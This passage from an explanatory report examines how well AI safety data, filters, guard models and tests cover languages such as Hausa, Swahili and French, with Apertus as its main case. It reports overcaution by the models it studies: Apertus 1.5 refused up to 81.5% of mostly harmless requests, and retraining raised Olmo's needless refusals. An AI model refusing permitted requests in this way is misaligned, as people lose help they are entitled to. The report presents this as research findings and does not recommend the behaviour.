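Because both languages went through the same steps, the auditors conclude that carelessness with Hausa did not cause the gap. They also take the result as evidence that the gap is fixable, which is less convincing. Swahili's success shows that the pipeline works for Swahili, and nobody redid the Hausa policies with more reviewers or a better translator. The automatic score may also be less accurate for formal Hausa, and one person reading 20 pairs could not determine whether it is.

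### Which harms have native-language data

The auditors sorted harmful content into six categories and checked whether each language had data that people originally wrote in that language. "Transcreated" means that translators adapted the text to the local culture.

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
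| Self-harm | None | Transcreated only | Native and translated |
| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translated only |
| Sexual content | Translated only | Transcreated only | Native and translated |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated only | Native | Translated only |

Neither African language has native data on self-harm or sexual content, and the auditors found no Hausa self-harm data of any kind. People often speak about both subjects indirectly, so a grammatical question translated from English may sound nothing like a Hausa teenager hinting at suicide.

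Unlike French, Swahili has native data on misinformation, because researchers collected tweets about an election. The auditors conclude that coverage depends on what local researchers had reason to study as well as on a language's resources.

The data within a category can also be narrow. All but one of the native Hausa and Swahili slices draw on Twitter. Every slice in the audit uses the Latin alphabet, although some people write Hausa in Ajami, a script derived from Arabic. The African datasets cover mixed speech better than the French ones do, since four of their slices include text that switches between English and Hausa or Swahili.

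### Labels and repeated text

If two people label the same tweet differently, a model trained or tested on it has no clear right answer. Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which the labellers agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A score of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Only six of the 25 slices have a figure of this kind for their own language. The two Hausa scores are 0.66 and 0.75. The three Swahili scores are 0.55, 0.55 after a second round of labelling, and 0.13. The one French figure, a related statistic, is about 0.47.

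The lowest score comes from XTREMESPEECH, for which Kenyan fact-checkers sorted passages into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech. The auditors blame the categories, which may not match distinctions that Kenyans make. Language may also contribute, since only about 8% of the Kenyan data is purely Swahili. Comparisons between datasets are rough because the Hausa scores use a version of kappa that tends to be higher when one label is much more common than the others.

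The ten Swahili slices also overlap. Four of the datasets contain the same pool of tweets, each with different labels, and one of the four combines three earlier collections for a total of 101,014 items. A model that does well on two of these four datasets has therefore not passed two independent tests.

A tenth Swahili slice comes from a sound test but could still mislead readers. Kenya's AI safety institute contributed 156 tasks to an international exercise on whether AI agents commit fraud or leak private information. Someone could reasonably report that a national institute had tested AI safety in Swahili, but none of the tasks covers any of the six harms in the table.

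### How far the audit reaches

The audit covers only one language at each resource level, so it cannot separate the effect of resources from other differences between Hausa and French. Researchers also disagree about how to define the levels. Some class a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, which puts Swahili in the same group as Hausa. The auditors class Swahili as mid-resource because developers can find more datasets for it.

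One person rated each slice, and the auditors did not measure how well their raters agreed, though they criticize others for the same omission. No native speakers checked how the auditors sorted each dataset's labels into the six categories. The auditors found datasets by searching and following citations, so they probably missed some, and they could not see companies' private data.

The auditors also suggest that a shortage of data helps explain why recent models protect African-language users less well in long conversations than in single exchanges. For Hausa and Swahili, UbuntuGuard is the only source of conversation data within the audit's scope. But the auditors report that failures in long conversations are about as common in English, where data are plentiful, so the shortage is at best part of the explanation.

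### Apertus: six different language counts

Claims about finished models are harder to check because most companies do not publish their training data. Apertus, a pair of Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, is an exception. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the models' data, filters and tests in enough detail to count the languages at each step.

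| Step | Languages |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 1,811 |
| Instruction examples in later training | 149 |
| General tests of the finished models | 94 |
| Quality filter on web text | 20 |
| Multilingual safety test | 12 |
| Toxicity filter | 9 |

An advertisement could truthfully quote any of these numbers, but none of them shows how much data each language received. The later training data include 46,170 examples in Romansh, which has about 60,000 speakers in Switzerland, and 7,339 in a set dedicated to African languages. The emphasis on Romansh makes sense for a Swiss project, and African languages may also appear in the much larger set of questions based on Wikipedia. But a language can be counted among the 149 with very few examples.

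### Removing 5% from each language

The toxicity filter covers English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. An existing multilingual model converts each document into a list of numbers. A small classifier trained separately for each language then uses those numbers to estimate how likely the document is to be toxic. The developers remove the 5% of documents in each language with the highest scores.

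A fixed share is not a fixed standard, because languages may differ in how much toxic text they contain. If q is the share of toxic documents and the classifier ranks them perfectly, the share that remains is

remaining share = max(0, (q − 0.05) / 0.95)

If a filter removes the most toxic 5% of documents in each language, a language where 15% of documents are toxic will still have 10.5% toxic documents afterward. In a language where only 1% are toxic, the filter removes all of them, along with four harmless documents for each toxic one. A page that is kept in the first language might therefore be removed in the second.

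A single cut-off score would not solve this, since a score of 0.8 from the Polish classifier may not mean the same as 0.8 from the Dutch one. Removing a fixed share at least limits how much harmless text a poor classifier can delete. To apply the same standard across languages, fluent readers would have to compare documents near each cut-off.

The developers seem to have chosen languages for which labels were available. Most of the labels come from the historical texts that Arnett and colleagues scored in nine languages, and Apertus has a filter for each of those languages except Latin. For Chinese, the developers added a set of comments labelled only for toxicity related to sexuality. Classifiers trained on old text may misjudge modern web pages, since those trained on modern web text misjudged old books.

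### How much text the filter reached

The filter covers nine of 1,811 languages, or about 0.5%, but a much larger share of the text. An appendix lists the documents in FineWeb-2, the web collection that supplied most of the non-English text, and the eight filtered languages other than English account for 53.1% of them.

The largest unfiltered languages are Russian, with 13.3% of the documents, and Japanese, with 8.2%. Both have plenty of text and many researchers who could label it. About 1,770 languages outside the 40 largest, including Hausa, Swahili and Telugu, make up 2.4% of the documents, an average of roughly 62,000 documents each. The filter did not cover nearly half of the non-English documents. Most of those are in widely written languages, but the filter also covered none of the text in the smallest languages.

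Even a detailed report can be unclear about which languages were filtered. One passage lists nine languages for the toxicity filter. According to another, the team applied no quality or toxicity filtering beyond the 20 languages with the most resources, which a quick reader could take to mean that all 20 had both kinds of filtering.

English text was filtered less than the list suggests. Hernández-Cano and colleagues exempted mathematics, code and two large English collections that other developers had selected for educational value, reasoning that this selection had already filtered them. In three of the five pretraining stages, covering about 8 of the larger model's 15 trillion tokens, all the general English web pages came from these collections. This is similar to the reasoning in the LangBridge paper, where a scholarly source is accepted in place of a check. That reasoning may well be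 right for most educational pages, but Longpre and colleagues found that selecting English text for quality slightly increased toxic output.

The developers also left personal information in the mathematics and code, because their patterns for email addresses and account numbers produced too many false positives there.

### A safeguard that needs no labels

Apertus also has a safeguard against memorisation that works the same way in any language. During pretraining, a program uses each run of 50 tokens to determine whether the model should learn from the next one, and skips about 2% of tokens. Since the same passage always produces the same gaps, the model never learns the exact continuation at those points, however often the passage appears.

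The developers planted extracts from old books in the training data, each up to 128 times. When given the beginning of an extract, the models reproduced the rest no more closely than they did for books they had not seen. Of the 10,672 passages, 22 were exceptions. These were famous passages from works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, and they appear on the web in many slightly different layouts.

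This helps most with long passages. A phone number of ten tokens has about a four in five chance of containing no gap (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82), so the method cannot replace removing personal details.

### Safety tests and faulty tools

Four of the five tests in the report's section on safety benchmarks are in English. The fifth, LinguaSafe, covers Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Czech, English, Hungarian, Korean, Malay, Russian, Serbian, Thai and Vietnamese. The developers filtered toxic text in only two of these twelve languages, English and Chinese. They also filtered it in French, German and five other languages, for which there are no safety scores.

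The larger model's LinguaSafe scores hardly vary by language. Averaged over five kinds of harm, they run from 46.6 in Bengali to 48.9 in Thai, with English at 48.8 (lower is better). But part of the test requires the model to pick unsafe requests from a lettered list, which measures whether it recognises harm, not whether it refuses to help. The model may handle harm equally well in all 12 languages, but similar scores on this test are weak evidence that it does.

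Hernández-Cano and colleagues also tested some risks by hand. The models usually declined to confirm false medical beliefs, but less reliably in languages with fewer resources. The team still released the models because they did much better on this than other open models. It also called for more systematic tests.

An appendix describes a fault in OpenAI's widely used moderation service, which scores text for violence and other harms. The team asked for an English translation of a Portuguese exchange in which one friend playfully threatens another, who laughs. The service did not flag the Portuguese, but it scored the English version 0.90 higher for violence, on a scale with a maximum of 1. A developer comparing languages with such a tool would have found the English more violent, although the content was the same.

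### What changed in Apertus 1.5

*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version, released in October 2026. The developers extended the quality filter from 20 languages to 100, again keeping a fixed share of documents in each, the best 10%. They did not change the toxicity filters. In the first stage of later training, about 16,000 of the 3.7 million text examples (0.4%) teach the models to refuse. The developers rely more on the stages that follow, which train the models on preferred answers and, for the smaller model, on a published charter of values.

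| Test | 8B, version 1.0 | 8B, version 1.5 | 70B, version 1.0 | 70B, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded (HarmBench) | 35.2% | 26.5% | 31.9% | 29.1% |
| Toxic continuations, English | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Toxic continuations, multilingual | 4.7% | 7.9% | 3.7% | 7.0% |

The new models comply with fewer harmful requests but produce more toxic text. Toxicity rose on both the English and multilingual tests, though the English figure started from almost nothing. The two tests use different prompts, so the gap between their scores is weak evidence of a difference between languages. The table gives only one overall score for the multilingual test, so it is unclear whether the increase there came from one language or all of them.

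Some of the improvement may come from excessive caution. The smaller model refused 3.6% of a set of difficult but mostly harmless requests after the first stage of later training and 81.5% at the end. The larger model's refusals rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Xu and colleagues point out that some of these requests deserve a refusal, so the trend is more informative than the final figure.

### How common the pattern is

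Apertus is unusual mainly because outsiders can see these mismatches. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers and found that few developers report safety work in several languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that few public datasets test safety in a particular language. Both reviews depend on what developers publish, so they may miss private tests. A buyer who sees only the published claim cannot count on those tests.

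### What "evaluated in N languages" means

The claim that a model was evaluated in N languages literally means that someone ran at least one test in each. That test may not have concerned safety. Most of the 94 languages in the Apertus evaluations appear only in tests of knowledge, reasoning or following instructions. A model can also be evaluated without passing. Apertus was released with a known weakness on medical claims in smaller languages, and UbuntuGuard was released with Hausa policies that fell below its creators' own threshold.

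The number of questions limits what even a perfect result can prove. If a model handled all 14 of LSR's Hausa questions safely, its true failure rate on similar questions could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. For a perfect result on TukaBench's 300 released items, the upper limit would be about 1%. Both figures assume that the judge made no mistakes, and they apply only to the kinds of harm each test covers.

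Suppose the health charity in northern Nigeria finds a model whose developer says it was "evaluated for safety in 14 languages, including Hausa". This counts slightly in the model's favour, because the developer at least considered Hausa. But the charity most fears a bad reply to a teenager who mentions suicide, and the auditors found no Hausa data on self-harm. The charity should assume that nobody has tested how the model responds in that situation, unless the auditors missed a dataset or the developer says it collected its own.

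## Ways to extend protection, their costs, and what rules require

The health charity cannot assume that anyone has tested its model on Hausa messages about self-harm. To add protection, a developer or deployer can screen messages with a second model, train the main model on safety examples in more languages, or edit the main model's weights directly.

### Guard models

The charity could have a guard model check requests and answers, and send anything it flags to a nurse. A guard works with any main model, because it leaves that model unchanged.

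In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe guards for 17 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Thai and Czech. They trained the guards on 1.91 million examples. About 1.47 million are translations, nearly all by machine, of an English safety dataset, and the rest come from real conversations with chatbots. Language models labelled the English examples, and each translation kept the label of its original.

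The usual score for a guard is F1, which combines two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful messages that the guard flags. On harmful requests in the team's own test, the best PolyGuard model scored 87.1 out of 100 and Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 68.0. A PolyGuard version with only half a billion parameters, which would suit an organisation with cheap hardware, scored 83.8. The team built this test from the same English dataset as most of the training examples, so tests from other sources are more informative. The table shows the best model's F1 on four tests from other sources.

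| Test | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX | 91.3 | 83.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 74.4 | 69.5 |
| MultiJail | 93.9 | 86.4 |
| XSafety | 72.1 | 35.3 |

The guard's score on XSafety is half as high in other languages as in English. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it does poorly on XSafety because the prompts are shorter than its training examples, but the English prompts are presumably just as short. The guard also caught only 46% of a set of toxic Thai tweets, although Thai is one of its 17 languages. The researchers could not extend their method to low-resource languages because they lacked good enough models for those languages.

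In August 2026 the chip company NVIDIA released a guard with 4 billion parameters that also checks images. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was trained in 12 languages, again without Hausa. On the PolyGuard requests, its F1 ranged from 78.1 in Thai to 84.6 in English. The general model it was built from had already scored 72.8 and 80.9, so it had most of the ability before any guard training. On another test, the guard did as well in Vietnamese and Russian as in English, though it was not trained on either. But both languages have plenty of digital text, so this result is weak evidence about Hausa.

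An operator can also give the NVIDIA guard a written policy. The charity's policy could allow frank questions about contraception and HIV, which a general filter might misclassify as sexual content.

Every guard flags some harmless messages. The NVIDIA guard wrongly flagged an average of 3% of harmless documents, charts and diagrams, mostly forms and scanned pages that resemble private records. Suppose the charity receives 1,000 messages a day, five of them harmful, and its guard catches four of the five but also flags 3% of the harmless ones. A nurse could manage to read the 34 flagged messages, but if the service blocked them automatically, about 30 patients a day would get no answer to harmless messages. Singh and colleagues warn that their guard may miss harm in less represented dialects and may block messages from some communities too often, as earlier toxicity filters did when they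 removed harmless African American English.

### Safety training from templates

A guard protects people only while someone runs it, whereas safety training changes the main model itself but needs examples in each language. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, describe a way to produce these examples in bulk. A language model replaces the harmful words in an English request with a labelled blank and translates the rest. It then fills the blank in the new language with something either harmful or innocent. "Where can I buy ___ without my family finding out?", for example, could be about an illegal weapon or a birthday present. Training on both versions teaches a model to consider what the person wants, not just how the sentence sounds.

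A language model writes a "cultural card" for each language, with local organisations, events or groups that fill some of the blanks. The team produced prompts in 44 languages from 2,500 English requests, and a separate test in 60 languages from 200 other requests.

They then trained four existing chat models, first on good answers and then with direct preference optimisation. The table shows results before and after both steps. The first two columns show averages across the languages of the 60-language test, and the last shows results on an English maths test.

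| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |

Safety improved nearly as much in languages that were missing from the training data, which is the most hopeful result for speakers of languages with no safety data. But the training made the models clearly worse at maths, and Olmo refused many more harmless requests. Neuwinger and colleagues think the maths loss may come from the general examples they mixed into the training data. If so, a better mixture would reduce it.

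The same template method produced both the training and the test prompts, which probably inflates the results. All four models also improved on a separate set of harmful requests, but they had initially complied with at most 2.1% of them. Two models improved on a test of toxic continuations and two got worse, including Llama, whose score rose from 4.4 to 6.1. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore does not reliably stop it from producing offensive text.

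Safety experts who together spoke 11 of the languages rated the prompts as natural and culturally fitting. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, often because the softened prompts still seemed harmful to them. The true rate of needless refusals may therefore be lower than the table suggests, and some training examples may have taught the models to answer questions that a careful person would refuse.

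### Editing the weights

Even template training takes a lot of data and computing. Merging separately trained specialist models, as Shin and Hwang did, avoids some of this. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) calculate a change to the weights without any training.

They first look for neurons that behave very differently on harmful and harmless requests. Amplifying the ones found in English made models safer in several other languages, but the effect varied. Low-resource languages shared fewer of these neurons with English, so amplifying them did less good there. The researchers therefore calculate a change, ΔW, to the weights that feed the neurons. They choose the change that minimises

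‖XΔW − D‖² + γ‖HΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

X holds the model's internal values for harmful requests in a language such as Bengali, and D is the gap between the neuron activity those requests produce and the activity that English ones produce. The first term closes that gap. H holds the internal values for harmless requests, so the second term keeps the model's behaviour on them much the same, and the third keeps the change small. γ and λ set how much the second and third terms count. A further restriction keeps the change simple, so that it does not fit quirks of the few examples used. A computer can find the exact solution in one pass.

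The team machine-translated 313 harmful English requests into seven languages. The table shows how many unsafe answers three of the models gave in four languages.

| Model | English | Japanese | Bengali | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 → 0 | 149 → 81 | 179 → 144 | 109 → 115 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 → 4 | 79 → 34 | 110 → 65 | 39 → 46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 → 3 | 39 → 9 | 98 → 60 | 48 → 24 |

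The edit helped in most cases, but both Llama models became slightly less safe in Hebrew, and the smaller one still gave unsafe answers to almost half the Bengali requests. The edit worked better when added to training. In Qwen2.5 7B, an existing multilingual training method alone reduced unsafe Bengali answers to 25, and adding the edit reduced them to 11.

Scores in maths and general knowledge barely changed in these three models, but those tests don't measure whether an edited model refuses innocent questions more often. The largest model had only 7 billion parameters. The judge was from the Qwen3Guard family, whose ratings of Swahili answers had conflicted with another judge's. A team using this method for Hausa would so need fluent readers to check the answers.

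### Tests that speakers write themselves

Translated tests can also miss local harms. When Neuwinger and colleagues filled the same sentences with either general or local references, models failed about equally often on both versions. But of the requests a model failed in at least one version, it failed only 40–45% in both.

Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj (2026), in *AlbanianLLMSafety*, avoided translation by having the test written in Albanian, which has about 7.5 million speakers. The 2,951 prompts average fewer than nine tokens and imitate what people might type. Some are written as if by a young or vulnerable person, and others as if by someone who wants to cause harm. They cover 11 subjects, including violence, health and family abuse. The largest is self-harm, with 395 prompts.

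Zaghouani and colleagues have not yet reported how any model answers the prompts in the dataset. They warn that the test may underestimate the risk because all the prompts are in Standard Albanian, while people often express harm in dialect or slang. A project manager checked every prompt, but the paper gives no measure of agreement and does not make clear whether one person or several wrote them. Other researchers have to request access to the dataset.

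Another weakness of the suggested scoring is that it counts an answer as safe if the model either refuses or redirects the user appropriately. A blunt refusal does not help a suicidal teenager, so a Hausa version should score refusals and redirections separately.

### Meta's word lists for 200 languages

Most of these projects cover a few dozen languages at most, but Meta's *No Language Left Behind* (2022) describes a translation system for about 200 languages and provides a list of toxic terms for each. The lists help catch insults that the system adds by mistake. In one case, it translated a Quechua sentence comparing something to the treatment of symptoms as "It's a pain in the ass."

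Meta showed that a company can build at least a basic safeguard for every language it serves. But almost all its word lists began as translations from English, mainly American English. Some English insults were hard to translate because other languages have no equivalent, and Meta found it even harder to add local insults that English lacks. For low-resource languages, it found only a few translators, so a list may reflect one person's idea of what is rude. Meta also warns against assuming the lists are suitable for moderation, since they match words in ordinary encyclopedia articles about the body.

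Researchers later applied the lists to 164 of the languages. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022), they asked people to look for toxic words the lists had missed, but to count a word only if it was another form of one already listed. The check could therefore find a missing plural, but not a common insult that the translators had never thought of.

Meta's newer system covers 1,600 languages and uses a classifier instead. According to *Omnilingual MT* (2026), the classifier is biased towards some languages, so the researchers subtract the average score, m, that it gives to harmless sentences in each language:

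added toxicity = (s − m) for the translation − (s − m) for the original

Here s is the classifier's score for the text. Anyone who compares toxicity across languages could use a correction like this. In a test of 207 languages, the classifier flagged fewer than 1.5% of translations. But the test sentences were all harmless, and the researchers acknowledge that such sentences may rarely lead a system to add an insult. They also tested only about an eighth of the system's languages.

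Translations can be poor, which limits any safety method that depends on them. The researchers estimate that their best model translates passably into English from 440 of 1,560 languages. Human raters gave the lowest possible score to most translations from Hausa into Arabic-script Central Kanuri, another language of northern Nigeria. The charity therefore could not reach Kanuri speakers by translating its Hausa safety examples.

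### The people who read and write the abuse

People doing any of this work must read abusive text in their own language, and sometimes write it. The Albanian project required 230 prompts about child exploitation as well as the 395 about self-harm. Its ethics statement covers how researchers may use the data, but describes no limits on the prompt writers' exposure and no support for them.

Other projects took some precautions. Kumar and colleagues recruited 191 people online to check translations and labels, paid them $12 an hour, and gave each person ten items per language. Meta told its translators in advance that the work involved toxic language and let them decline it. It also recognised that in some countries a person could get into trouble for producing such text, even as a translation. For some subjects, Singh and colleagues generated examples by machine because they considered it unsafe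 for people to write them. None of these papers measures how the work affected the people who did it, so they don't establish whether the precautions worked.

Protecting annotators can make the labels less reliable. Measuring agreement requires at least two people to read the same text, which doubles the exposure. According to *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, at least one project left out agreement figures for this reason. The auditors consider this defensible but point out that languages with few annotators then end up with the least verified data. They ask creators to state the reason and describe what they checked instead. A project could also have a second person label a few hundred items, which would give a usable estimate of agreement with far less reading.

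Finding readers is a bigger obstacle than paying them. Reading 3,000 random passages in one language would take 50 hours and cost $600 at $12 an hour, but the readers must be fluent, understand the subject and be willing to do the work. In a small community, they may also know the people being abused, or have suffered similar abuse themselves.

### What the law requires

Developers decide for themselves whether to do most of this work, but the European Union does require some disclosure. Under its AI Act, anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market has to publish a summary of the content used to train it, even if the model is free and open. The European Commission published a template for these summaries in July 2025. It asks developers to:

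- give the approximate amount of training data and its general characteristics, including languages
- name the main public datasets, and say whether they used licensed, user or synthetic data
- list the web domains that supplied the most text (the top 10%, or fewer for small companies)
- describe how they respected copyright holders' objections and how they avoided or removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material.

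The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce it from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Under the template, a developer who pretrained a model on web data would have to say so, and could not imply that the data were mainly academic. But the template has no question about how much text there is in each language, or whether the developer tested the model's safety in any of them. Its question about illegal content misses harmful content that is often legal, such as insults or wrong statements about malaria doses. A developer could also answer that question truthfully by describing a filter that works only in English.

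The rule would probably not apply to the creators of a model like LangBridge. The Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. The data used to join LangBridge's component models were tiny compared with Llama 2's pretraining data. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not specify which languages to test.

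### What companies have promised

The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026 deal with languages more directly, but they are voluntary. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they state the need to strengthen models' abilities across languages and to develop tests for under-represented languages and cultures. This is a useful aim, but it doesn't specify a test or a deadline for a language such as Hausa.

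The Forum's own brief of July 2026 is more specific and equally voluntary. Since no company can test all 7,000-plus languages in depth, it suggests that companies test a few priority languages fully, test more at a basic level, and set a minimum safety standard for low-resource languages. It does not define that standard. The brief recommends broader coverage for tests of deliberate misuse, because someone who wants to get around a safeguard can choose any language.

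The Forum also advises companies to have native speakers write tests, and to report results by language, dialect and type of harm rather than as one average. It wants the most sensitive questions kept private so that they neither help attackers nor leak into training data. Keeping them private seems reasonable for chemical weapons and cyberattacks, the subject of the brief, if companies still publish their methods and results. The brief sets no standards for suicide or medical advice, the charity's main concerns.

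### A release note that follows the auditors' advice

The auditors' recommendations are also voluntary, but a small team could follow most of them. The auditors ask dataset creators to publish a table with the size, origin and format of the data in each language, and to check that the released files match the paper. Creators should state the licence, or say that it is unclear, and list every earlier dataset they reused. Developers should not assume that a test of single questions covers long conversations.

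The auditors also suggest that conferences require anyone who claims a dataset is multilingual to provide a table broken down by language. The ACL checklist does not ask about each language separately.

For a model that joins mT5 to MetaMath-13B, as LangBridge does, a release note in this spirit might read:

> The developers joined mT5 and MetaMath using 200,000 English examples from MetaMathQA, which derives from two research sets of maths problems. They expect little offensive or personal content in these examples because of their source, but they did not check a sample. Most of the training text was used earlier, to pretrain the original models. Google pretrained mT5 on web pages in 101 languages. Meta has not released the pretraining text of Llama 2, on which MetaMath is based. The developers inspected neither set of text, and both probably contain offensive and personal content. They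 have not tested the joined model for safety in any language, and its maths scores are not evidence that it refuses harmful requests. Before the model is offered to the public, fluent speakers should test it in every language it is meant to support.

| | English | Telugu | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples used to join the models | 200,000 | None | None |
| Maths accuracy (MGSM) | 67.6% | 36.4% | Not tested |
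| Safety examples added | None | None | None |
| Harmful requests tested | None | None | None |
| Harmless requests tested for needless refusals | None | None | None |
| Long conversations tested | None | None | None |
| Fluent safety reviewers | None | None | None |

The developers could write this table in an hour, since they already know every entry. Filling in the Hausa column would take longer. As a start, Hausa speakers could write 300 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones on the same subjects, and read the model's answers. If they found no unsafe answers to the harmful requests, the developers could replace one "None" with a failure rate, probably less than 1%, for requests of that kind.
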